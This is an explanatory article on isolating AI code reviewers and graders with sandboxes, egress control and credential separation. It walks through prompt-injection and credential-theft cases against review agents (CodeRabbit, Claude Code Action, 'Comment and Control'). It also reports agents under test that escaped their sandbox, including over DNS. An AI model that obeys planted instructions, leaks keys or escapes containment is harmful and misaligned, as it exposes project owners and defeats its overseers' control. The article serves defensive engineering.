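# Sandboxing and credential isolation for AI systems that review or evaluate code

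## What AI code reviewers and graders are given access to

Software teams keep their code in a repository and usually change it through pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of edits into the accepted version of the code, the base branch. On a public project, anyone can copy the repository, edit the copy (a fork) and ask the maintainers to merge the edits. On many projects, the first reader of a pull request is now a reviewer, meaning an AI system that reads the proposed change and reports on it, with or without tools to run the code. A grader is the program or model that decides whether submitted code passes, for instance by running tests that the submitter has not seen.

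AI code reviewers and graders both handle material that nobody has vetted. A reviewer needs access to a model, a copy of the code and a way to post its findings. A grader needs the hidden tests and somewhere to write the score. The risk arises when the same process handles unvetted material and has the owner's permissions. Sandboxing limits what that process can reach, and credential isolation keeps tokens and keys outside it.

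### One pull request, from event to comment

The maintainers of a small public library on GitHub might add an AI reviewer. A contributor they don't know could then fork the library, rewrite a date-parsing function, add two tests and open a pull request.

Opening a pull request is an event, and GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs workflows in response to events. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists one or more jobs, each with its own permissions. The maintainers write the workflow and choose which event starts it, and that choice determines most of what the job is allowed to do. The contributor writes nearly all of the event's contents, including the title, description and branch name.

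GitHub then starts a runner, the machine that executes the job. This is usually a virtual machine that lasts for one job, though some projects use their own hardware. A runner may hold repository contents, cloud credentials, keys for outside services, tokens for publishing packages, and the GITHUB_TOKEN that GitHub issues to the job, according to Microsoft's threat intelligence team, which studied AI workflows of this type in 2026. The contributor has written none of this. A token is a string that lets whoever holds it act on a service within set permissions, and a secret is any credential an attacker could reuse. By default, everything in an action shares a single trust domain, as GitHub's *Under the hood* explains, and credentials sit in environment variables and configuration files that every process can see.

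The checkout step copies the project's files onto the runner. If the workflow checks out the contributor's version, the contributor controls the source, the tests, the build script and the list of dependencies. The contributor also controls any agent configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which a coding agent loads as instructions from the project's owner. Copying these files doesn't execute them, but installing dependencies or loading a configuration file afterward can be enough to run an attacker's code. Researchers once ran their own code on the servers of CodeRabbit, a hosted review service, by opening a pull request.

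Anthropic's Claude Code Action runs the company's Claude model inside a workflow. The surrounding program reads the event, fetches the diff, description and comments, and builds a prompt from them. The maintainers may have written only a few paragraphs of that prompt, and the contributor several thousand lines. The model may also see text that a person reviewing the same pull request does not. Microsoft found instructions inside HTML comments, which browsers don't display but which remain in the raw text the model reads.

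The model requests actions such as running tests, opening a file or searching for a function, and the surrounding program carries them out. Each tool has the permissions of the process that runs it, and that process can differ from tool to tool. Claude Code Action could run shell commands in a sandbox with credentials removed. A sandbox restricts which files, processes and network addresses the programs inside it can reach. The file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the agent's own process. In a lab test, Microsoft's researchers used text of the kind an outsider can put in an issue to steer the model into reading that process's environment, which contained the key for Anthropic's models. They reported the flaw on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in a release of May 5.

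Last, the job uses a token with write permission to post a comment under the project's own automation account. The model writes the comment, and the contributor's text influences it. On a public project anyone can read the comment, so it can also expose a stolen key. GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running AI agents inside Actions, separates the agent from this step with what GitHub calls safe outputs. The agent records its write requests as data, and a separate job checks them and carries them out.

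### Two triggers

The `pull_request` and `pull_request_target` events can give an AI reviewer's GitHub Actions workflow very different access. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains the reasoning behind each.

With `pull_request`, GitHub runs the workflow file from the merge commit, a trial merge of the contributor's edits into the base branch. A stranger can therefore rewrite the workflow, so GitHub gives jobs on pull requests from forks a read-only token and no other secrets. With `pull_request_target`, the workflow file comes from the repository's default branch, and so do the files that the checkout step fetches unless someone changes the setting. By default, only code that the project has already accepted runs, so GitHub supplies the secrets and a token with write access.

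| For a pull request from a fork | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | The pull request's merge commit | The default branch |
| Files fetched by default | The pull request's merge commit | The default branch |
| Job token | Read-only | Can have write access |
| Other secrets | Withheld | Available |

Either arrangement is sound by itself, because only the owner's code ever runs with access to secrets. This protection fails when a maintainer uses `pull_request_target`, checks out the contributor's version and runs it. Security researchers call this a "pwn request".

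Maintainers may pick the privileged trigger for ordinary reasons, such as labeling incoming pull requests or running tests that need a private package registry. An AI reviewer adds two more reasons, because it needs a secret key to call a commercial model and write permission to post comments. Under `pull_request`, a workflow reviewing a fork has neither, so a project that wants AI review of outside contributions is under pressure to choose a privileged trigger from the start.

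GitHub (2020) introduced the `workflow_run` event, which starts a second workflow after a first one and gives the second secrets and a read/write token. GitHub Security Lab recommends splitting the work between the two. An unprivileged job builds the pull request and saves its results as an artifact (a stored file that one job hands to a later job), and the privileged workflow picks up the artifact and posts the comment. This design suits a test suite better than an AI reviewer, because the part of the reviewer that reads the contributor's text also has to call the model. The artifact also remains untrusted, since a stranger's code may have written it.

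In a campaign that began on March 11, 2026, attackers sent more than 500 malicious pull requests aimed at the privileged trigger `pull_request_target`, over 475 of them from one account within 26 hours, according to 三木 (2026), in *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃 500以上の不正PRで認証情報取得に成功した例も*. The security company Wiz put the success rate below 10%, and most of the targets had protections that held. That rate could still mean up to about 50 successes, and one compromise can spread to other projects. *github actions security in python packages* (2026) reports that attackers used this trigger in March 2026 to harvest tokens from Trivy, a security scanner. About three weeks later they used stolen tokens to redirect 75 of the project's 76 version tags, and the same chain of attacks led to malicious releases of two Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx.

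GitHub has been tightening the defaults. In June GitHub (2026) released a version of its checkout step that, in the common cases, no longer fetches a fork's code in these privileged workflows. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announces that Actions will block the trigger in public repositories from that date unless a policy explicitly allows it. Private repositories will keep the old behavior.

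Neither change covers `issue_comment`, the event that fires when someone comments on an issue or pull request. This gap affects AI reviewers that start when someone mentions them in a comment, because they run on this event. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) quotes two security developers at the Python Software Foundation who warn that the event carries the same risk, with the repository's token and secrets present. In April 2026, attackers used a comment to get a malicious release of the package elementary-data published.

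### Why reading is not safe either

GitHub allows a workflow to use the privileged trigger with a fork's code only if the workflow inspects that code as data and never executes it. A program that counts changed lines can meet this condition, but it is harder to meet with a language model, which may treat the data as instructions.

Prompt injection is text placed in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he coined the term after SQL injection, an older attack in which a user's input becomes part of a database command. Both attacks come from mixing trusted and untrusted content in one channel. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users try to persuade a model to produce output that embarrasses its vendor. Developers who confuse the two tend to think the problem is the vendor's,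 but a reviewer that follows an injected instruction acts with the developers' own project token.

A model receives the maintainers' instructions and the contributor's diff as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. Developers can partly defend against attacks in the diff by adding a warning to the prompt or screening the input with a classifier. Willison objects that the 95% detection rate vendors advertise for their filters is a failing grade in web security.

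If a filter stops 95% of injection attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one through in 14 tries. Pull requests are free to open, and a real attacker would revise the wording after each failure, so assuming independence probably overstates the filter's protection. In Microsoft's lab test, the injected text also got past the model's tendency to refuse to reveal credentials and GitHub's scanner for known credential patterns.

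Designers of these systems use filters as one layer of defense and plan for that layer to fail. Microsoft recommends a system prompt that declares issues, comments and file contents untrusted, mainly to reduce noise and block simple attacks. In its threat model for Agentic Workflows, GitHub assumes that the agent will try to read and write state it should not, and will abuse the channels it is allowed to use.

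### Two tests for a dangerous combination

If no one can guarantee that a model will ignore a planted instruction, it makes sense to ask what a misled model could do. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. He advises people who combine tools to avoid having all three at once.

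Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously and needs at least human approval or some other reliable check. Meta's version is broader because C includes changing state. If an outsider gets an agent to alter a release, the agent fails Meta's test even if no data is sent out.

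The date-parsing pull request meets both descriptions if the maintainers run the reviewer in the simple way, with its model key and job token on the runner. The pull request itself is the untrusted content. The key and token are the private data, since the library's code and discussion are public. The external channel is the review comment, which the reviewer is there to post.

Giving up any of the three properties has a drawback. The project could drop A by reviewing only code from people it trusts. GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, an early guide to Agentic Workflows, describes a similar default, in which workflows that start on a pull request ignore forks unless the workflow's author allows them. Our outside contributor then gets no AI review. Restricting C means a maintainer approves each comment before it appears, which undoes much of the labor saving, and Meta warns about users who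 confirm such prompts blindly. For public code, B is the easiest property to give up, and much of the engineering goes there. The date-parsing job needs some program to make authenticated calls for the model, but the model doesn't need to hold any credential. B is harder to give up for a private repository, since the code under review is itself the private data.

A reviewer that passes the test can still produce an incorrect review. Meta says that the rule does not protect against lower-consequence results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. Treating misinformation as lower-consequence seems fair for a chatbot, but a code reviewer's product is its response. A planted instruction that makes the reviewer report "no problems found" on a malicious change can be serious if a maintainer or an automatic merge relies on that report.

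### The grader's version of the problem

A grader scores submitted code, usually without a pull request or comment thread. In a benchmark for coding models, for example, a model receives a bug description, then writes and submits a patch. The grader applies the patch to a copy of the project, runs hidden tests and records a score. The benchmark's operators wrote the tests, the reference solution and the program that reports the result.

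The Rule of Two fits a grader that runs submitted code better than the lethal trifecta does, because the trifecta requires external communication and the grader's machine may have none. The submitted code is the untrustworthy input, the hidden tests are the sensitive material, and writing the score is a change of state. If all of this happens in one process, or in processes with the same permissions, the submission can reach the tests or the score while it runs, without having to fool a language model. If the grader is itself a model that reads the submission, prompt injection is also a risk.

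An attacker may try to get a credential or alter the repository through a code reviewer, or get an undeserved pass from a grader. In both settings, the reviewer or grader handles material from the party it is judging, on a machine that also holds things that party should not be able to read or change.

### Three older ideas and four controls

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user operates with only the privileges the job requires. For example, an AI reviewer that only comments on pull requests does not need a token that can publish packages.

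*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file for its debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it even though the user had no permission to change that file. The compiler got its authority from one party and the file name from another, and had no way to record which authority applied to which request. An AI reviewer has the same problem, with the added difficulty that any sentence in the diff can be the confusing input.

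Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied privilege separation to OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program. They split the server into an unprivileged process that handles network data and a small privileged monitor that performs a limited set of operations on request. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process still has to go through the monitor, which checks each request. The monitor also holds the server's private key and signs on the unprivileged process's behalf. Much of the current work on AI reviewers uses a version of this split, with the model on the unprivileged side.

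Four controls follow from this. The first is to run the reviewer's tools and the submitted code in a sandbox with egress control, which limits the outside network addresses that programs in the sandbox may contact. The second is to keep tokens and keys out of that sandbox and have a separate program make authenticated calls for the model. A hijacked agent then has no tokens or keys to steal, though it can still misuse any calls the other program accepts.

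Containment and withholding do little when a checkout is full of files that a stranger wrote and that tools act on. The control for that is to rebuild the workspace. Each run starts from a clean baseline made from trusted, pinned files, and the contributor's changes are brought in only as data. A grader does the same when it restores its own copy of the tests before scoring. The final control is staging, in which the component that reads untrusted material produces a request or result, and a smaller component with the authority to act checks it before anything is written, merged, released or scored. GitHub's reason for staging applies even to an agent with no secrets, because such an agent can still flood a project with pointless issues or add objectionable links to its pages.

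GitHub Agentic Workflows became generally available in October 2026 with read-only defaults and separate jobs for writing. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), these protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs that a project adds.

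## Containing the programs a reviewer runs

CodeRabbit, a hosted review service, runs dozens of conventional code-checking tools alongside its language model. Researchers once broke into the service with a pull request that exploited one of those tools. Nils Amiet of Kudelski Security found the flaw in January 2025 and published the details that August in Amiet (2025), *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*.

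CodeRabbit ran Rubocop, a linter that checks Ruby code for style problems and likely mistakes. Rubocop can load extensions written in Ruby, and a configuration file specifies which ones. CodeRabbit looked for this file anywhere in the repository under review and passed it to Rubocop. In a private test repository of his own, Amiet opened a pull request containing a configuration file and an extension. The linter skipped small changes, so he included enough ordinary Ruby code to trigger it. Rubocop loaded the extension and executed it on a production server, where the environment variables held the service's secrets.

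Those included keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the database password, and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app. The app key was the worst to lose because its holder can issue access tokens for any repository on which a customer has installed the app, including private ones, and the app had permission to read and write code. A token lasts ten minutes at most, but the holder can issue another. Customers had installed the app more than 80,000 times. CodeRabbit's website advertised a million repositories under review, but Amiet notes that this figure probably includes repositories on GitLab and other platforms, so the GitHub key may have reached fewer.

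CodeRabbit's model also reviewed the malicious pull request and correctly warned of a critical security risk. The warning did not protect the server, because the service was already executing the code when the model posted the comment.

CodeRabbit already had a sandbox, but Rubocop was running outside it. CodeRabbit's chief executive writes in *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that the company disabled Rubocop within an hour, replaced the exposed secrets within three hours and moved the linter into the sandbox within twelve. According to Amiet's timeline, the company confirmed the fix six days after his report. An audit found no other service outside the sandbox and no sign that anyone else had used the flaw. Automated checks now block any deployment that bypasses the sandbox.

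### What a review executes

An AI reviewer with tools may run much more than linters. On the date-parsing pull request, this could include the model's shell commands, the contributor's function and tests, the build script, and the dependency installer, along with any scripts the packages run during installation.

People tend to leave linters off this list, because a linter is supposed to read code without running it. That is true of the code it checks, but often not of its extensions and configuration, and in a pull request the contributor can supply both. Amiet considers it close to impossible to block every such route across dozens of tools, since any update may open a new one. He recommends assuming that outsiders can run code through these tools, and isolating the tools with no environment variables and only the files they need. (Choosing which configuration files to load at all is a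 separate control, and a later section covers it.)

A developer might instead have the agent's own software inspect each command before running it. NVIDIA's red team explains the weakness of this approach in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. Once an approved command starts a second program, the agent's software can no longer monitor or control what happens, and attackers commonly use an approved tool to call a forbidden one. Matching on program names is no better, because hostile code can rename a tool or reimplement it. Operating-system restrictions apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

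The other common failure is leaving some tools outside the sandbox. NVIDIA observes that many agents sandbox only their shell tool, so file editors, search tools and start-up scripts run with the agent's full permissions. CodeRabbit's linter and the file-reading tool in Claude Code Action were both left outside in this way.

### From a separate user to a separate machine

To open a file, start another program or send data over a network, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation layers differ mainly in which kernel receives that request and how much of the machine the program can see. If many sandboxes share one kernel, a flaw in that kernel puts all of them at risk.

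**A separate user account** is the oldest layer. The operator runs the tools under an account that can't read the service's files, and the kernel enforces this through ordinary file permissions. The tools and the service still share the kernel, the network and every file open to all users. One wrongly set permission exposes a file, and a kernel flaw can expose the whole machine. The layer adds almost no overhead, since a process under another account starts about as fast as any other.

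**Linux namespaces** give a process its own view of the machine. The operator can limit that view to a few directories and the process's own children, with no network. Bubblewrap is a small launcher that sets this up without administrator rights. Anything the operator leaves out is much harder for the process to reach, but the process still uses the host's kernel. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists Bubblewrap's start-up time as about 30 milliseconds, though Wang and Zheng did not measure this themselves. They also say Bubblewrap offers little control over individual system calls and can't allow one network host while blocking another.

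Wang and Zheng's tool, Sandlock, uses the Linux features Landlock and seccomp to restrict file access and system calls. It adds about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model, and they recommend a microVM instead of Sandlock for running hostile code from many customers.

**A container** combines namespaces, limits on memory and processor time, and a packaged set of files called an image. Docker is the best-known system for running containers. Containers share the host's kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the Kubernetes container platform, warns that a single kernel vulnerability is enough to let a program escape.

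Most of the time Docker takes to start a container goes to its surrounding software rather than to isolation. Khan (2026), in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, timed 50 starts for each of several images and storage types. On a cloud machine with solid-state storage, Docker took 554 to 568 milliseconds, of which creating the namespaces took about 8. Image size hardly mattered, but a hard disk roughly doubled the time. Docker's overhead can be avoided by directly running runc, the low-level program that creates the container. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) reports 44 milliseconds for runc in one configuration.

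**A user-space kernel** sits between the container and the host. In gVisor, a program called the Sentry intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself, while another, the Gofer, provides access to files. The host's kernel receives fewer kinds of request, so hostile code can attack less of it. An attacker who breaks out of the container into the Sentry needs another flaw to reach the host.

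Sandboxing can slow programs down, depending on what they do. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, pure computation runs at full speed, while programs that make many system calls or file operations slow down. (Most of the guide's tests use an older and slower method of interception than the one gVisor now recommends.) *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports 2 to 5 milliseconds of extra delay per new network connection and sequential file reads that were 20 to 40 percent slower. A linter or compiler that opens thousands of small files would probably slow down more than a chatbot.

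Compatibility also matters, because the Sentry reimplements Linux behavior. Engineers who run millions of these sandboxes a day report on the gVisor site that they made more than 74,000 side-by-side comparisons with ordinary containers, and found and fixed incompatibilities behind about 1.7 percent of their test cases. An incompatibility may cause a reviewer to raise a false warning or a grader to fail a correct submission, so an operator should run known-good solutions through the sandbox before trusting the grader's scores.

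**A microVM** is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly. It boots its own kernel on virtual hardware, which a program on the host called the virtual machine monitor supplies. Hostile code that takes over the microVM's kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To reach the host, it has to break the monitor, as *SideKernel* (2026) explains, or the host's own support for virtualization. Firecracker is one such monitor, and Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services use it, as do the agent sandboxes sold by E2B and Vercel. Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside lightweight virtual machines, so a team can keep its existing container tools.

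Published start-up times for Firecracker vary widely. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) reports 94 milliseconds, or 30 with a pre-configured machine, measured until software inside signals that it is ready. *Nanvix* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a median of 1,055 milliseconds, but this includes network setup and the time until a small web server inside has answered a request. Restoring the machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of a running system, cut that to 69 milliseconds. The *Nanvix* figures are more useful for comparing layers because they come from the same test on the same server. A plain process took 3 milliseconds and gVisor took 161, although the slowest one percent of gVisor starts took 1.2 seconds or more.

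| Layer | Shared with the host | What lets hostile code out | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user | Kernel, network, many files | A careless permission or a kernel flaw | About 3 ms, as for any process (*Nanvix*) |
| Namespaces (Bubblewrap) | Kernel | A kernel flaw, or a path left in view | About 30 ms, not measured (Wang and Zheng) |
| Container (Docker) | Kernel | A flaw in the kernel or the container software | 554–568 ms on solid-state storage (Khan) |
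| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A reduced part of the kernel | A flaw in the Sentry, then one in the host | 161 ms (*Nanvix*) |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Hardware and the monitor | A flaw in the monitor or in virtualization | 1,055 ms, or 69 ms from a snapshot (*Nanvix*) |

The times in the table were measured on different machines with different clocks, so they are not evidence that gVisor starts faster than a plain container. gVisor usually runs under Docker, which adds its own overhead.

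How much a one-second start-up matters depends on how often the reviewer starts a sandbox. *Caging the Agents* puts a single model response at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so starting one microVM per review adds little to the time spent on model calls. But an agent may run dozens of commands a minute, and at Khan's figure, starting a fresh container for each of 40 commands would take about 22 seconds in total. The sensible arrangement is to create one sandbox per pull request and run every command for that review inside it. Reusing the sandbox for the next pull request would save more time, but whatever the first contributor left behind can affect the second review.

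Memory is a bigger constraint for anyone running graders in bulk. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One of its machines can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. DeepSeek uses containers for most software-engineering tasks and keeps microVMs for security-sensitive work, which looks reasonable given the fourfold difference in density. This approach is harder to copy for a service that runs strangers' code next to other customers' code.

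### The agent container in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub's design for agents inside Actions uses containers, but many coding agents break in a bare container because they need a full machine, with compilers, interpreters and whatever else the earlier steps of the job installed. Reinstalling everything inside the container would duplicate the setup and, as GitHub points out, require opening the firewall to more download sites.

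GitHub mounts the runner's whole file system read-only inside the agent's container, under a directory called `/host`, so the agent can run the installed compiler but can't alter it. Read-only access would still let the agent read secrets such as keys, so GitHub covers selected paths with empty temporary layers that exist only in memory. Programs see an empty directory at each of these paths, and anything they write there is lost when the container is removed. Finally, a chroot makes `/host` the root of the file system for the agent, so programs keep their usual paths.

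The project's reference documentation, GitHub's *Security Architecture*, describes a looser variant in which the container gets only some system directories read-only and can write to the user's home directory and `/tmp`. Access to the home directory matters because many tools store credentials there and shells run start-up files from it. A maintainer whose workflow logs in to a cloud service before the agent starts should check where that login saved its files.

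GitHub puts the agent on a private network with a firewall. Rules in the runner's kernel redirect web traffic to a Squid proxy, which forwards only requests for domains on the workflow's allowlist. The setup program drops its permission to change those rules before it launches the agent, so the agent does not inherit that permission. Calls to the model go through a separate container, described in the next section, that holds the model key.

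All of these containers run on one virtual machine, the runner, and share its kernel. GitHub says that its guarantees depend on the kernel, the container software, the firewall and the other trusted containers, and that the higher layers may fail if these do. The virtual machine boundary protects GitHub and its other customers from the job, but only a container boundary separates the contributor's code from the container holding the project's model key. A kernel exploit could therefore reach the key without leaving the runner.

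### Egress control and its gap

Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) compares OpenShell, which filters an agent's network traffic but can't stop a kernel exploit, with a sandbox based on Kata, which contains the exploit but lets the traffic through. In the CodeRabbit case, the attacker's code could have sent out every secret it found inside even the strongest microVM if the machine had open internet access.

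Egress control usually takes the form of an allowlist. A list of IP addresses is weak because one address can serve many customers of the same cloud provider. A list of domain names is better, but each name has to be translated into an address through a DNS lookup, which is itself network traffic. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which the sandbox's network filter did not cover. In *Tracekit Box*, Ghosh (2026) uses this incident to argue for removing lookups from the sandbox altogether.

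Tracekit Box, an open-source system from Ghosh's company, runs each agent job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. A program on the host carries every connection. It looks up the domain name once, refuses addresses that belong to the host, the internal network or the cloud provider's metadata service (which often hands out temporary credentials), and then connects to the same address it checked. If the sandbox did its own lookup, a hostile domain could resolve to a harmless address for the check and an internal one for the connection. Ghosh reports that all 13 of the project's end-to-end checks pass, but these are the developer's own tests of the intended behavior and don't cover everything an outside attacker would try.

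These measures don't control what the sandbox sends to a destination on the list. Ghosh acknowledges this and gives the example of the public proxy for Go packages, which fetches material from elsewhere on request and can pass workspace data along when it does. If the reviewer installs dependencies, the list has to include package registries, so even a list of reputable destinations may include one that can relay data elsewhere.

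The code host is the hardest destination to exclude, because an AI reviewer on GitHub reads from GitHub and ultimately posts there. The project's repository and the attacker's are on the same domain, so a domain allowlist can't distinguish them. Even if the agent could reach only the project's repository, the firewall would treat a public comment containing a stolen key as normal traffic.

Sandlock can narrow the gap with finer rules that restrict the type of web request and the path as well as the host, so that a tool may download from one address on a site but not upload anything. To apply these rules to encrypted traffic, the sandbox has to trust a certificate that lets the proxy read the requests, and some tools will refuse to trust it. Tracekit Box holds a connection to an unlisted host for up to two minutes while a person decides whether to allow it, but a reviewer that runs when nobody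 is available would wait and then fail.

Turning the network off is simpler, and many steps of a review don't need it. A linter rarely does, and the date-parsing tests shouldn't. Installing dependencies does require network access, so the workflow can install them with access to one registry and then cut the connection before it runs the tests. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock to tighten its rules at this kind of transition. The installation step remains exposed because a package script may run while the registry is reachable, so that step should have no access to secrets.

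### Why a short-lived runner is not a sandbox

Operators sometimes call a GitHub-hosted runner a sandbox because GitHub discards the machine after one job. A program that a contributor plants during one job therefore can't remain there until a later release job, and files from successive reviews don't accumulate for an attacker to find. NVIDIA recommends short-lived sandboxes for this reason. Projects that run jobs on their own permanent hardware lose this protection unless they rebuild the machine between jobs.

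But stealing a credential takes less than a second, and the job's credentials are on the runner while the job runs. Amiet's extension collected CodeRabbit's environment variables and sent them out in a single request. Destroying the server right afterward would not have helped, because the app key worked from anywhere until CodeRabbit replaced it. A short-lived runner limits how long an intruder can stay on the machine. Boundaries inside the runner determine what the intruder can reach in the meantime, and GitHub Actions has none by default.

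### Choosing a layer

In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This makes it hard to justify choosing an isolation layer on the assumption that the program inside will stay there unless an outsider misleads it. A project that reviews only its own employees' code avoids most hostile text, but it still runs a capable agent with a shell. The choice of layer should depend on what lies outside the boundary and how bad it would be to lose it.

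In a hosted service such as CodeRabbit, a program that escapes its sandbox could reach every customer's code, so a shared kernel is a poor choice. Running each review in its own microVM, restored from a snapshot, adds perhaps a tenth of a second. Cloud machines are usually virtual already, and running a microVM inside one requires nested virtualization. Where the hardware doesn't support that, gVisor is the natural fallback, since it doesn't need nested virtualization, according to Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for isolating agents.

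The small public library differs because GitHub already supplies a fresh virtual machine for each job, and the things worth stealing on that machine are the project's own keys. The maintainers could add a microVM inside the runner, but running the contributor's tests in a separate job with no secrets and no network would probably help more. A container is then adequate for most purposes, because code that escapes it reaches a machine that holds only a copy of public code.

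Ranking sandboxes by isolation strength also has limits. *SideKernel* accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but leaves open how a microVM compares with a policy-based sandbox such as macOS's, which depends on the threat and the quality of the implementation. Tracekit Box handles the network carefully but does not yet use the extra confinement that Firecracker provides for its own monitor process. CodeRabbit's sandbox failed because one linter ran outside it, which a stronger sandbox would not have prevented. An operator with a week for this work would do well to list every program the reviewer starts and confirm where each one runs before adding a stronger layer of isolation.

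## Keeping tokens and keys away from the reviewer

During a review, software needs credentials to log in to the model provider and to post the review comment. If a contributor takes control of the reviewer through submitted text or code, the harm depends largely on which credentials the reviewer can access.

### The credentials around a review

| Credential | What it allows | How long it works | What a thief could reach |
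|---|---|---|---|
| Job token (`GITHUB_TOKEN`) | The permissions the job declares | Until the job ends | One repository |
| Personal access token | Whatever its owner selected | Until it expires or the owner revokes it | Every repository it covers |
| Model API key | Model calls billed to the project | Until someone revokes it | The project's quota and budget |
| OIDC token | Proof of which workflow is running | Minutes | Any service that accepts it in exchange for a credential |
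| Cloud credential | Whatever the account's administrator granted | Hours if temporary, otherwise until someone replaces it | Up to the whole cloud account |
| A review service's private key | Issuing tokens for its customers | Until the service replaces it | Every customer's repositories |

The date-parsing review needs only a model key and a job token. The other credentials tend to be present because the same runner also deploys or publishes the project, or because a hosted service keeps its own credentials on the review server, as CodeRabbit did. OpenID Connect (OIDC) is a standard for signed statements of identity. A workflow that deploys to a cloud service can present one instead of storing a cloud password.

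Programs routinely copy credentials, so the original is rarely the only copy. A new process normally inherits all the environment variables of the program that started it. If the agent's model key is stored in one of those variables, it also reaches the linter, the tests and any script that a dependency runs during installation. On Linux, other processes under the same account can also read a process's environment, and a process with administrator rights can read another's memory.

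Other copies of tokens and keys are on disk. By default, GitHub's checkout step saves the job token for later Git commands, and a program that can read Git's saved settings may be able to read the token too. Login steps for cloud services and package registries often leave credential files behind, sometimes in a temporary directory.

Logs are an easily overlooked way to leak secrets, since anyone can read them on a public repository. Claude Code Action normally leaves the results of the agent's tools out of the log, but Anthropic's security guide for the action, *Security*, warns that GitHub's debug mode automatically turns on full output. A maintainer who turns on debug mode to find out why the reviewer is failing may therefore publish whatever the agent reads.

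### Issuing less, for less time

The most reliable control is not to issue the credential. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, the README for its action that runs the Codex agent on GitHub, includes a sample workflow in which the reviewing job can only read the repository's contents and the checkout step does not save the token. A separate job, which has write permission and never runs the agent, posts the comment.

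OpenAI has not always shown the setup this way. As of May 2026, a sample in its developer documentation gave the reviewing job write permission on pull requests and left the checkout step at its default, even though a separate job did the posting. A project that copied the sample keeps the unnecessary permission until someone edits the file.

If the job needs a credential, the maintainers can limit its scope. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, with alerts for unfamiliar addresses and sudden spikes in traffic. Separate keys also make it easier to revoke one quickly without stopping the other workflows. Anthropic limits its GitHub app to a short-lived token for one repository. But the app also requests several permissions, including write access to workflows, for features that Anthropic has not built yet. Under least privilege, the company would request those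 permissions only once the features exist.

A shorter token lifetime helps most against an attacker who steals a token gradually. Anthropic advises against giving the action a personal access token when outsiders can trigger the action, because an attacker could recover an unchanging token piece by piece over several runs. A job token is different in every run, so fragments from different runs can't be combined into a working token.

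Short-lived credentials help less if an attacker can exchange them for ones with more access. *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an attack on Claude Code Action in which instructions injected into an issue lead the agent to expose the workflow's OIDC credentials. The attacker could exchange these for write access to the action's source repository. Thousands of projects refer to the action by a version tag, so altered code would have reached them the next time their workflows ran. Anthropic's example workflow had a setting that let any user trigger the agent.

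### Stripping credentials from child processes

An agent can remove credentials from the environment of each shell command before running it. Anthropic made this automatic in a March 2026 release of its GitHub action, for workflows that accept requests from people without write access. The agent's software removes Anthropic keys, cloud credentials and GitHub's OIDC tokens, but leaves the job token so that helper scripts can still call GitHub. In its security guide, Anthropic calls the removal "best-effort" and says it does not eliminate the risk.

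The agent's main process keeps the model key because it makes the model calls. In the lab test described earlier, Microsoft's researchers exploited this through the file-reading tool, which ran in the same process. They first had an AI model run automated probes for an hour without the source code, which found nothing. They then gave the model the action's code, directed its analysis and found the gap. Anthropic's fix blocks a list of files but leaves the key in the process, so the protection depends on the list being complete.

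A stripped command can also look for credentials in other processes. Security researcher Aonan Guan showed this in April 2026 with an attack he named "Comment and Control", a pun on the command-and-control servers that hackers use to direct malware. His attack uses GitHub to carry both the instructions and the stolen data. Guan (2026) explains in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* that he found the problem in one Anthropic product, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test the same approach on agents from Google and GitHub.

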